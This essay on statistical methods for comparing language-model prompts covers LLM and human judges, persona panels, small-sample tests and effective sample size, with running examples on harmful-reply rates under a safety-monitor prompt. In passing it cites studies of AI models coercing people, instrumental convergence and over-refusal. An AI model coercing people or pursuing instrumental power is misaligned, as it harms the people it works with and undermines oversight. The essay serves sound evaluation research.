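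Length and warmth are especially likely to confound the comparison when one prompt is a persona, since detailed roles tend to produce longer answers. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instructs its judge model not to be influenced by length. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it may not work on a model or a person. Publishing the word counts and the result for pairs of similar length lets readers see how much of the lead comes from longer replies. The result for similar-length pairs can't replace the main one, because the extra length sometimes contains the useful advice.

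A preference vote is even less informative for a harmful request. One rater may prefer the refusal and another the more entertaining answer, but neither vote shows whether the model gave dangerous instructions. A study should ask about safety separately, with a question such as "Does this reply give steps that would help someone carry out the request?", and preferably use separate raters, so that preferring the friendlier reply doesn't affect the safety rating. For factual advice, raters also need a reference to check it against, such as the expert-validated answer that raters had in *Response drift*.

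The two questions suit different methods. In a pairwise choice, the rater only has to say which reply is better, which makes small differences easier to notice and avoids the problem of raters using a numerical scale differently. But the result is relative, so a persona that wins 70% of the votes may still give dangerous advice. Rubric scoring rates each reply against written anchors, so it can show that the winner was unsafe or that both replies were fine. However, raters need more training, and the scores can't show improvement on a reply that already has the highest score, as with Claude's 2.00 in the Oxford test.

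Raters agree less often on finer scales. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, two people judged whether an answer had changed in the relevant way. They agreed on 84% of cases with a two-way label (κ = 0.68) and on 68% with a five-level rubric (κ = 0.54). These figures are from before the two settled their differences, which makes them more informative than agreement after a discussion.

The Incremental Instruction study used both methods. Three people scored 100 replies from 1 to 5 on five aspects of the writing. For a separate set of 30 pairs, raters chose which reply followed the instructions better and which was better overall. Only one person judged each pair, so these choices can't show how often raters would disagree.

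*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) combines the methods by asking LLM judges to score every criterion and then give an overall preference. Human raters who score first may feel obliged to make their preference match the scores, so collecting the preference first is safer if it is the main outcome. For the safety monitor, I would use pairwise votes on ordinary questions and a yes-or-no rubric on harmful ones.

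### LLM judges checked against people

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies overnight, and sometimes it agrees with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people labelled 30 replies each for violations of a rubric. The LLM judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and pairs of people labelling the same replies agreed 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

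However, overall agreement can hide a judge's failure to notice rare problems. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge called all 105 replies faithful, which matched the human labels on 102 but missed all three inaccurate replies, giving a kappa of zero. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that checked pairs of sentences in a grammar benchmark. Some agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, whereas a single human judge found 47%.

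Planting errors is a good way to expose this weakness. In *S²-MAS* (2026), two AI judges, GLM and DeepSeek, scored 100 descriptions of people, and each came within one point of the human average in 94% of comparisons. The researchers then removed required information from 24 descriptions. GLM lowered its score for all 24, but DeepSeek did so for only two. Someone testing the safety monitor could insert a dangerous sentence into 25 harmless replies from each prompt and count how many the judge catches.

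Replies to both prompts need this check, because a judge may be more accurate on one prompt's replies. Suppose 30% of replies are harmful under both prompts. The judge misses 5% of the harmful replies under the control prompt but 20% of those under the persona prompt, because the persona leads the model to use more cautious language. The judge would report rates of 28.5% and 24%, and the persona would seem to have made the model safer. *SciIntBench* (2026) gives some evidence that a judge's accuracy can vary in this way. Three people labelled 1,000 replies, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request to break research norms. Agreement between the judges and the people varied with the framing and was lowest for covert requests, on which the people also agreed least with each other.

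The two LLM judges in that study agreed 96.3% of the time (κ = 0.94), more closely than any two of the people did (κ = 0.85 to 0.89). That is reassuring about consistency, but two models can make the same mistake. Adding judges from different developers reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. A judge validated on one quality may be useless for another, which is a particular problem when testing prompts meant to make a model more caring. Similarly, a blinded human review in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) supported the judge's yes-or-no decisions but not its choice among eight labels, where agreement was 58.5% (κ = 0.48). The label to check is the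 one used in the final result. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checks that label because its pipeline combines several decisions into each one, and mostly correct decisions can still produce a wrong label.

LLM judges need blinding as well. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), the judges didn't know which model had written each description of an animation, but an audit found that their prompt included the average score of a human comparison group. The study then compared the models with that same average. According to the audit, including the average in the prompt raised the judges' scores and made the comparison partly circular. Reading the complete text sent to the judge is the surest way to find such leaks.

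*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) tried to reproduce the spread of human opinion as well as the majority view. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each pair of replies 50 times, in random order and with extra randomness in its output, and the researchers correlated its vote shares with those of human raters. The spread of opinion is a better target than a single verdict. But the variation across 50 runs of one model comes from random sampling rather than from the different preferences that make people disagree, so a good match on one set of dialogues may not carry over to another.

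Once a judge has passed validation, researchers usually discard the human ratings and rely on the judge alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends keeping the human ratings and treating the judge's scores as cheap supporting data. In the simplest version, people score a random subset of the pairs, and the researcher subtracts the judge's error on that subset from its result for the full set. Suppose the judge's scores show an improvement of 8 points across 1,000 pairs. If they show 9 points in the subset and the human ratings show 5, the judge's error is 4 points, and the corrected estimate for the full set is also 4.

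### AI personas checked against people

Some researchers give the judge model persona prompts, so that a panel of simulated people with different values rates each reply. *A Persona-Based Evaluation Framework for Pluralistic Alignment in Generative AI* (Karagöz, 2026) argues for such panels partly because models can maintain assigned perspectives very consistently. But this consistency doesn't show that real people with those values would give the same ratings.

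The most direct check is *LLM Pluralism Evaluation*, an unfinished project self-published by the GitHub user willjgriff. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered 18 contested questions, on subjects such as taxes and refugees, in at most 80 words. A Mistral model playing people with different worldviews rated how reasonable each answer was, from 1 to 5. In a follow-up, 74 people took a short questionnaire about their values and gave 656 ratings of the same answers. After exclusions, 64 people and 572 ratings remained.

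| Worldview | People | Correlation with AI persona |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 11 | 0.47 |
| Nationalist | 9 | 0.41 |
| Tech sceptic | 14 | 0.36 |
| Collectivist | 20 | 0.21 |
| Globalist | 5 | 0.14 |
| Tech optimist | 5 | 0.08 |

All six correlations are positive, with an average of 0.28, but the last two are indistinguishable from chance. The correlations may understate the personas' accuracy. Each person rated only about nine of the 54 answers, so many group averages must come from one or two ratings, and the questionnaire assigned some people to a worldview they held only mildly. However, human libertarians agreed with the AI nationalist (0.42) almost as much as with the AI libertarian, so the personas may reflect a general political leaning instead of a specific worldview.

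The AI personas also gave more extreme ratings than their human counterparts. Human libertarians gave the answers an average of 3.49, while the AI libertarian gave 2.24. Human globalists gave an average of 3.20, while the AI globalist gave 4.15. The prompts probably contributed to this, because they instructed each persona not to be fair or balanced. The AI libertarian was also instructed to give a 1 or 2 to any answer that promoted redistribution or state control, a rule the human libertarians didn't have.

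Two further personas failed before the human study began. In three separate runs, the religious one consistently rated about 95% of the answers 1 or 2, and the secular one rated about 85% of them 4 or 5, so their ratings were of no use for telling answers apart. The ratings also depended on the model. When Llama 3.3 70B played the personas instead of Mistral, most ratings were 4 or 5, and the correlation between the collectivist's and the globalist's ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.41.

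Larger studies of simulated survey respondents suggest why such panels represent disagreement poorly. The preprint *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used four public datasets to separate each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from it. The models predicted the averages fairly well but accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the departures. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everybody was more accurate than using the personas.

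Richer descriptions helped only a little. With GPT-4.1 in one dataset, the share explained rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. Most of the unexplained share wasn't random noise. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation in their departures was stable.

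*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, on 52 attitudes, and found that a persona's answer to one question predicted its other answers much better than a real person's did. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), seven models did worst on personas from political and religious minorities. One model scored 25% on a supporter of the BNP, a party in Bangladesh, and 26.7% on a Buddhist, while the human panel never scored below 75%.

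Automated ratings are more accurate when they predict an average. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, an ICLR paper, measured how fully the answers of eight models covered the range of public opinion in a US-representative study of 1,209 people. An automated version of the benchmark closely reproduced the human results (ρ = 0.88). A researcher comparing two prompts could use automated raters to find promising wordings cheaply, but would still have to ask members of a particular group to learn whether that group would object to the chosen prompt.

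## Tests and intervals for small samples

A blinded comparison of two prompts produces a count of votes, which is often small because human ratings cost money. Suppose raters prefer the framed reply to the control reply in 20 of 30 pairs. If both replies were equally likely to win each pair, the framed reply would still win at least 20 pairs about one time in 20. The calculations below assume that the pairs are independent, as they would be if 30 different raters each judged a different task.

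### A preference in 20 of 30 pairs

The sign test gives the probability of a result this lopsided if raters were equally likely to choose either prompt's reply. Thirty votes can fall in 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 equally likely patterns, and 53,009,102 of them contain 20 or more votes for the framed reply:

P(20 or more) = 53,009,102 / 1,073,741,824 = 0.049

The two-sided test doubles the one-sided probability because the control reply could have won by the same margin, giving p = 0.099. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher can't claim that raters prefer the framed reply, but the result doesn't show that they have no preference either. One more vote for the framed reply, 21 of 30, would have given p = 0.043, which is below the threshold. That sensitivity to a single vote is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as a boundary between real and unreal effects.

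An interval is more informative. The Wilson interval contains every true preference rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, with the standard error calculated from p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √[p(1 − p)/n]

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.667, n = 30 and z = 1.96, the interval is centred on 0.648 with a margin of 0.160, so it runs from about 49% to 81%. The framed reply might therefore be anywhere from slightly less popular than the control to four times as popular. A strong preference for the control is unlikely, and the best estimate favours the framing prompt.

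### How many pairs to collect

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. For a true preference rate p, the number of pairs that gives 80% power is roughly

n = {[1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))] / (p − 0.5)}²

If raters truly prefer the framed reply 65% of the time, the top line is 1.381 and the bottom line is 0.15, so n is about 85. The exact sign test is a little stricter than this approximation and needs 90 pairs. The requirement rises steeply as the preference weakens:

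| True preference for the framed reply | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

With only 30 pairs and a true preference of 65%, the power is about 36%, so the study would probably miss the effect. A significant result in favour of the framing prompt requires at least 21 votes, or 70%, so a study that did detect the effect would overestimate it. If small studies are published mainly when their results are significant, the literature will therefore overstate how well prompts work.

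Ties reduce power too. The sign test leaves them out because a rater with no preference provides no evidence about direction. If the raters had tied on 10 further pairs, the p-value would still be 0.099. Giving half of the ties to each side would change the result to 25 of 40 and raise p to 0.15, because it treats the ties as coin tosses and adds noise that the raters never produced. A researcher who expects ties on a quarter of the pairs needs about 114 pairs to get 85 usable ones.

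*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, had this problem when it compared accuracy at two levels of difficulty on 30 matched sets of questions. For all eight models, the same level had higher accuracy in more sets than the other level did, but many sets were tied, and the sign test was significant for only one model (p = 0.019).

The number of ties is worth reporting even when the test leaves them out. A split of 20 wins, 10 losses and 10 ties has the same p-value as 20 wins, 10 losses and 70 ties, but raters chose the framed reply over the control 25 percentage points more often in the first case and only 10 points more often in the second. That difference would matter to a company deciding whether to adopt the prompt.

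### Why pairing matters

Safety tests usually count harmful replies instead of votes. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 28 of 76 scenarios at baseline and to 21 with a framing prompt. These rates, 37% and 28%, are close to the averages in the relational-ethics experiment. The totals alone don't show how many scenarios changed, and very different patterns can produce them:

| | Consistent change | Mixed change |
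|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both prompts | 21 | 11 |
| Harmful only at baseline (improved) | 7 | 17 |
| Harmful only with the framing prompt (worsened) | 0 | 10 |
| Harmful under neither prompt | 48 | 38 |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 95% interval for the change in points | fall of 16 to fall of 2 | fall of 22 to rise of 4 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant scenarios, those that had different outcomes under the two prompts. If the framing prompt had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to improve or worsen, so the exact version of the test is a sign test on improvements and worsenings. With seven improvements and no worsenings, p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016. With 17 improvements and 10 worsenings, p = 0.25, the probability of a split at least that uneven in 27 fair coin tosses.

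The second pattern is a weaker result and also suggests a different kind of change. The prompt altered the outcome in more than a third of the scenarios, often for the worse, much as an ordinary paraphrase might. It could still have a real benefit, but detecting it would take more scenarios. If the true share of improvements among discordant scenarios is 65%, the test needs about 85 discordant scenarios for 80% power, or about 240 scenarios in all at this rate of discordance.

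The intervals in the table use a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one scenario to each discordant count. If b scenarios improve and c worsen out of n, let b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval for the fall is then

(b′ − c′) ± 1.96 √{[b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²] / (n + 2)}

The difference between the two observed rates always equals (b − c)/n, so readers can use it to check a published comparison. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a preprint, reports that o3 and Claude met experts' criteria in 9.5% of cases and Gemini in 21.4%. It also reports that, on the 70 prompts all three agents had in common, the discordant prompts were evenly split for every pair. An even split means equal rates, and no whole number out of 70 gives 9.5%, so either the headline rates come from a different set of prompts or one of the figures is wrong.

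*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a large-sample approximation for McNemar's test, χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which produces p = 0.023 for the consistent change instead of the exact 0.016. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

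The exact test is conservative because small counts can produce only certain p-values, and few fall just under 0.05. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. It lowers the two p-values in the table to 0.008 and 0.19, and the p-value for 20 of 30 votes to 0.071. The preprint *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared the two versions on simulated pass-or-fail data. The exact test gave false positives 1.0% of the time and detected 28.4% of real effects, compared with 1.9% and 33.2% for mid-p. Mid-p is therefore a reasonable default if the researcher chooses it before seeing the votes.

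### Unpaired replies, ratings and shuffled labels

Fisher's exact test is for unpaired replies, such as when a researcher randomly gives half of the tasks to each prompt. It holds the total number of harmful replies fixed and calculates how often dividing the replies at random would split the harmful ones at least as unevenly as observed. In the example, 49 of 152 replies are harmful. Randomly dividing the 152 replies into two groups of 76 produces a split at least as uneven as 28 to 21 about 30% of the time, so p is about 0.30.

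That is also the best a reader can do when a paper publishes only the totals, but it would hide the fairly clear result for the consistent change in the table. Researchers should therefore publish the outcome for every scenario. Fisher's test is conservative even when the replies are unpaired. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a peer-reviewed ICML paper on small evaluations, explains that the test matches a Bayesian analysis that starts by assuming one model is perfect and the other always fails.

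The sign test wastes information when raters give scores, because it ignores the size of each difference. Suppose a model answers eight tasks under each of two prompts, and raters score the replies out of 100. The reply to the framed prompt scores 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12 points higher on six tasks, and 1 and 2 points lower on the other two. The sign test gives p = 0.29 for six wins out of eight.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then adds up the ranks of the losses. Here the two losses are the smallest differences, so they have ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 3. Only 5 of the 256 possible patterns of wins and losses give a total of 3 or less, so p = 2 × 5/256 = 0.039.

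This gain depends on the differences being comparable, so that an improvement from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale means about as much as one from 4 to 5. The test also assumes that the differences would be spread symmetrically around zero if there were no effect. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) follows the usual practice of using McNemar's test for right and wrong answers and Wilcoxon's for an LLM judge's ratings. On simulated five-point ratings, Arawjo found that Wilcoxon's test detected 47.2% of real effects and the sign test 40.8%.

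A permutation test works with almost any measure. If the prompt made no difference, the labels "framed" and "control" would be interchangeable within each task. The researcher swaps them at random and recalculates the result thousands of times, then counts how often the shuffled result is at least as extreme as the real one. With eight tasks, a computer can instead try all 256 combinations. For the average difference in the example, this also gives p = 0.039.

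The method is most useful for measures whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as d′. It could test whether the rise in d′ under Barmina and colleagues' supportive-refusal prompt was larger than chance would often produce.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Some tests in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) had no shuffled result as extreme as the real one. The usual formula adds one to both the number of extreme shuffles and the total, so p is never zero. With 9,999 shuffles and no extreme result, p = 0.0001.

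### Zeros and perfect scores

A model that gives no harmful replies in 15 attempts may still give them fairly often. If its true rate were 20%, it would still produce 15 safe replies in a row 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). With no harmful replies in n attempts, the upper end of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), which here is 3.84/18.84, or 20%. As a rough rule, zero events in n attempts rules out rates above about 3/n, so showing that a harmful behaviour occurs less than 1% of the time takes about 300 safe replies with no harmful ones.

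The simplest interval, the Wald interval p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], fails when every reply has the same outcome because its width is then zero. *LatentMD* (2026) gives the example of 180 successes in 180 attempts, for which the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval from 97.9% to 100%. GPT-4o refused all 40 requests as the persona Spiral, which is compatible with a true compliance rate as high as 9% if the requests were independent.

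Comparisons are also uninformative when the baseline failure rate is near zero. Under Hryszko's neutral passage, Claude Opus 4 coerced people in 4 of 200 replies. Even if the trust passage had lowered this to zero, Fisher's test would have given p = 0.12, so the experiment could not have shown a significant improvement for that model. For paired results, the exact McNemar test can give p < 0.05 only if at least six scenarios change, and with exactly six, all must change in the same direction. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports no p-value when fewer than five pairs are discordant. This rule is sensible but slightly lenient, because five discordant pairs cannot give a significant result either. A short pilot can show whether the baseline fails often enough for an improvement to be detectable.

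### Normal approximations and their critics

Many published error bars use the Wald interval or a close relative. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the distribution of the average of independent scores approaches a normal curve as the number of scores grows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic preprint, did much to set out this approach for language models when many developers simply put the highest score in bold. He recommended reporting a standard error with every score, analysing differences question by question, and using a power calculation to check that a test is large enough for its purpose.

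Miller's case for pairing is still sound. Some questions are hard for both models (or under both prompts), and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. The variance of the average difference is

(Var A + Var B − 2 Cov AB) / n

The covariance term measures how much the scores rise and fall together. In Miller's illustration, two sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.5. He says pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of a half. With half the variance, 100 paired questions are as informative as 200 unpaired ones.

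Bowyer and colleagues object to using the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size.

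They accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of independent questions. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that better methods are just as easy to run and work as well in large samples. This seems right, though how much the choice of method matters depends heavily on the result. For 20 of 30 votes, the Wald interval runs from 50% to 84%, close to Wilson's 49% to 81%. For 0 of 15, the Wald interval is useless because it runs from 0% to 0%.

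Arawjo's simulations, with 15 to 100 items, support most of this criticism. They included many success rates near 0 and 100%, where the Wald interval is weakest. With 15 items, the Wald interval contained the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson's. Both papers also advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeated samples from the study's own data. If those data contain no failures, no bootstrap sample will contain any. For paired pass-or-fail data, Arawjo found that the basic bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100.

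For paired data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval because its worst coverage in any simulated setting was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it gave fewer false positives. But the Bayesian method detected slightly more real effects (24.4% against 20.4%), and on real benchmark data the two were almost equal on a combined measure of width and accuracy. Both are much better than the bootstrap. For single rates, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds all the common alternatives to Wald reasonable and leaves the choice to the user.

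Another reply is that the appropriate interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the simple standard error is valid for the broader claim but too large for the narrower one. Someone who cares only about how a prompt performs on the 76 scenarios could get a narrower interval by collecting several model responses to each. Most claims about framing prompts are broader, because the prompts are meant for use beyond the test scenarios.

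None of these intervals corrects for a biased judge. Arawjo found that running ordinary tests on an LLM judge's scores produces too many false positives. For five-point ratings, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. This is probably because a small, steady bias is more likely to produce a significant result when there is little random error. The solution extends the earlier correction based on a human-rated subset. Arawjo's software applies it to nine common tests and requires at least 15 human labels. With this correction, a moderately good judge, whose scores share 40% of their variance with human ratings, adds about as much information as 50% more human labels would.

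### Adding a prior

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that raters prefer the framed reply, which a p-value does not. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each preference rate was before the study. For votes, a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is convenient because updating it requires only addition. After w wins and l losses, it becomes Beta(a + w, b + l).

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After 20 wins and 10 losses, the prior becomes Beta(21, 11), with a mean of 21/32, or 66%. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 49% to 81%, the same as the Wilson interval after rounding.

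The uniform prior may give too much weight to large effects. It treats a rate of 95% as equally plausible to one of 52%, though prompts often have small effects and ordinary rewording can change a model's answers a lot. A sceptical prior such as Beta(20, 20) is centred on no preference and puts 95% of its weight between 35% and 65%. It is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and adding 38 earlier votes, split evenly. With this prior, the same 30 votes give a posterior of Beta(40, 30).

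| Prior | Estimated preference | 95% interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 50% | Probability that it exceeds 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 66% | 49% to 81% | 96% | 89% |
| Sceptical, Beta(20, 20) | 57% | 45% to 68% | 89% | 64% |

Under both priors, the framing prompt is probably better than the control. The priors differ more on whether the advantage is large enough to matter. A company might switch prompts only for a preference above 55%, which is likely under the uniform prior but only slightly more likely than not under the sceptical one. With 200 wins in 300 pairs, the estimates would be 67% and 65%, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

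Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors and warn that stronger priors can be arbitrary and introduce bias. This is a fair concern, since a researcher could choose a prior after seeing the votes to get the desired answer. Fixing the sceptical prior in advance and publishing results under both the uniform and sceptical priors removes most of this risk, and lets readers judge how much the conclusion depends on optimism about the prompt.

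### Showing that a prompt makes no difference

Researchers often want to show that a prompt has no effect, for example that a safety monitor does not increase over-refusal. A non-significant result can't show this, because a small study will usually be non-significant whether or not the effect exists. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a preprint, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid problems under either of two prompts. The p-value is 1, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +16 percentage points.

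Equivalence testing assumes that a difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, to try to reject the possibility that the true difference lies outside it. A common shortcut is to check that a 90% confidence interval falls entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test has its own 5% error rate.

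Suppose a preference between 40% and 60% counts as practically equal. Even a 15-to-15 split would not establish equivalence, because its 90% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 64%. If raters have no preference, the researcher needs about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence with this margin, and four times as many if the margin is half as wide. The 20-of-30 result therefore shows neither a preference nor equivalence.

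A Bayesian analysis can address the same question without a separate test. With the uniform prior, there is about a 10% probability that the true preference in the 20-of-30 example lies between 45% and 55%. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) similarly fits a Bayesian model to every null result on accuracy so that readers can see which effects remain plausible.

For over-refusal, only an increase would be harmful, so a one-sided non-inferiority test is enough. Suppose a safety-monitor prompt makes a model refuse 8 of 250 harmless requests that it answered at baseline, and answer 6 that it had refused. McNemar's test gives p = 0.79, which by itself proves little. But the 90% interval runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.4, so a company that had decided in advance to tolerate a rise of up to 5 points could accept the prompt. If it had set the limit at 3 points, it would need to test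 more requests to decide.

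## Which observations count as independent

The tests for small samples assumed that 30 different raters each judged a different task. Having three raters judge the same ten pairs is cheaper and also produces 30 votes, but those votes carry less information because votes on the same pair tend to agree. If one framed reply contains an obvious mistake, all three raters will probably vote against it.

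The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones collected. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the calculation from survey sampling:

effective sample size = N / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

The effective number of independent votes is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of votes, m is the number of votes per pair, and ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same pair. With 30 votes, three per pair and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the votes carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. If 20 of the 30 favoured the framed reply, the 95% interval widens from 49%–81% to roughly 42%–85%.

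Adding raters to the same 10 pairs soon stops helping. A hundred raters per pair would produce 1,000 votes, equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and no number of raters could raise that above 20 (10 pairs divided by 0.5). Thirty pairs with one rater each would be better, provided that the raters are different people. If the same three people judge every pair, a rater who likes long answers will favour them throughout, and adding pairs won't remove that preference from the result. *LearnLM* (2024), which compared AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because each participant and expert had assessed every system several times.

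### Which factor has to be numerous

Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as independent ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one run of a network, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times.

Repeated replies from a language model to the same question cause the same problem. Miller considers a set of questions where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Ten replies to each of 100 such questions estimate the average score as precisely as single replies to 250 questions, and even unlimited replies would only match single replies to 300. Removing the model's randomness makes every reply to a question the same, but each question then scores either 0 or 1, so the average is no more precise than with one random reply per question.

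Questions about the same passage also provide overlapping evidence. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Paraphrases of a task should be grouped in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

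An experiment on framing prompts has at least five sources of variation: tasks, prompt wordings, repeated replies, raters and models. The claim being tested determines which of these the experiment needs many of.

| Claim | What the study needs many of |
|---|---|
| This exact prompt makes this model safer | Tasks |
| The safety-monitor role makes this model safer, however the prompt words it | Tasks and wordings |
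| People prefer the replies | Tasks and raters |
| The role makes language models safer | Tasks, wordings and models |

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a single model showing a behaviour is enough to establish that a language model can show it.

For the broadest claim in the table, the variance of the average effect is roughly

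V = σ²_T/T + σ²_W/W + σ²_M/M + σ²_R/(TWMR)

T, W and M are the numbers of tasks, wordings and models, and R is the number of replies for each combination. The first three σ terms measure how much the prompt's effect varies across tasks, wordings and models, and the last measures the randomness of single replies. A company that tests one exact prompt on one model can drop the W and M terms, because it isn't generalising to other wordings or models.

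Suppose the standard deviations are 30 percentage points for tasks, 4 for wordings, 10 for models and 50 for replies. With 100 tasks, one wording, three models and one reply per combination, the standard error is 8.2 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 1,000 would lower it only to 7.1. Using the same 3,000 replies per condition on 100 tasks, five wordings and six models would lower it to 5.4.

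The wordings in the earlier example, five safety-monitor prompts and five controls, can be treated as a sample. The average rate of harmful replies was 29% with the safety-monitor prompts and 35% with the controls, and the standard deviation within each set was 3.8 points. The standard error of the 6-point difference is therefore 2.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 11.6 points. The safety-monitor role probably reduces harmful replies on these tasks, but five wordings per set are too few to estimate the size of the reduction precisely.

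LLM judges are another source of variation that extra tasks can't average out. In the preprint *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judges scored 42 combinations of model and prompt on several benchmarks, making 350,000 judgements in total. When judges rate single replies, each favours some systems more than other judges do, and adding questions measures this bias more precisely but doesn't remove it. Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, one judge from a panel of six current models could not reach the conventional reliability target of 0.80 with any number of questions, but five judges could. In pairwise comparisons, the maximum reliability rose to 0.99 and one judge was enough, although replies shown first won 8.6 points more often than the same system's replies shown second.

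### What a few models can show

If the claim is about language models in general, each model provides one observation of the prompt's effect. The sign test then shows how little a few models can establish:

| Models moving in the majority direction | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.008 |

Even if all three models improve, the prompt may therefore be as likely to harm a model as to help it. Testing each model on 10,000 tasks would prove that these three improved, but p would still be 0.25 for models in general. In Burnat and Davidson's pilot, the evaluation frame lowered refusals in four of five instruction-tuned models, which gives p = 0.375 on the same test.

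In *I tested whether relational ethics reduces instrumental convergence*, five of the 24 models got worse. If the other 19 all improved, p is 0.007. However, the models come from only seven developers. If each developer counts once, six improvements out of seven would give p = 0.125.

### Models that share data and methods

Counting each developer as one observation is strict, but counting each model as one overstates the amount of independent evidence. Linguists call a similar difficulty Galton's problem. As *Computational Typology* (2025) explains, two languages may share a feature because they have a common ancestor or because their speakers were in contact, so fifty related languages don't provide fifty independent tests of a theory. Language models have a common ancestor when developers build them on the same weights, and something like contact when one is trained on another's output.

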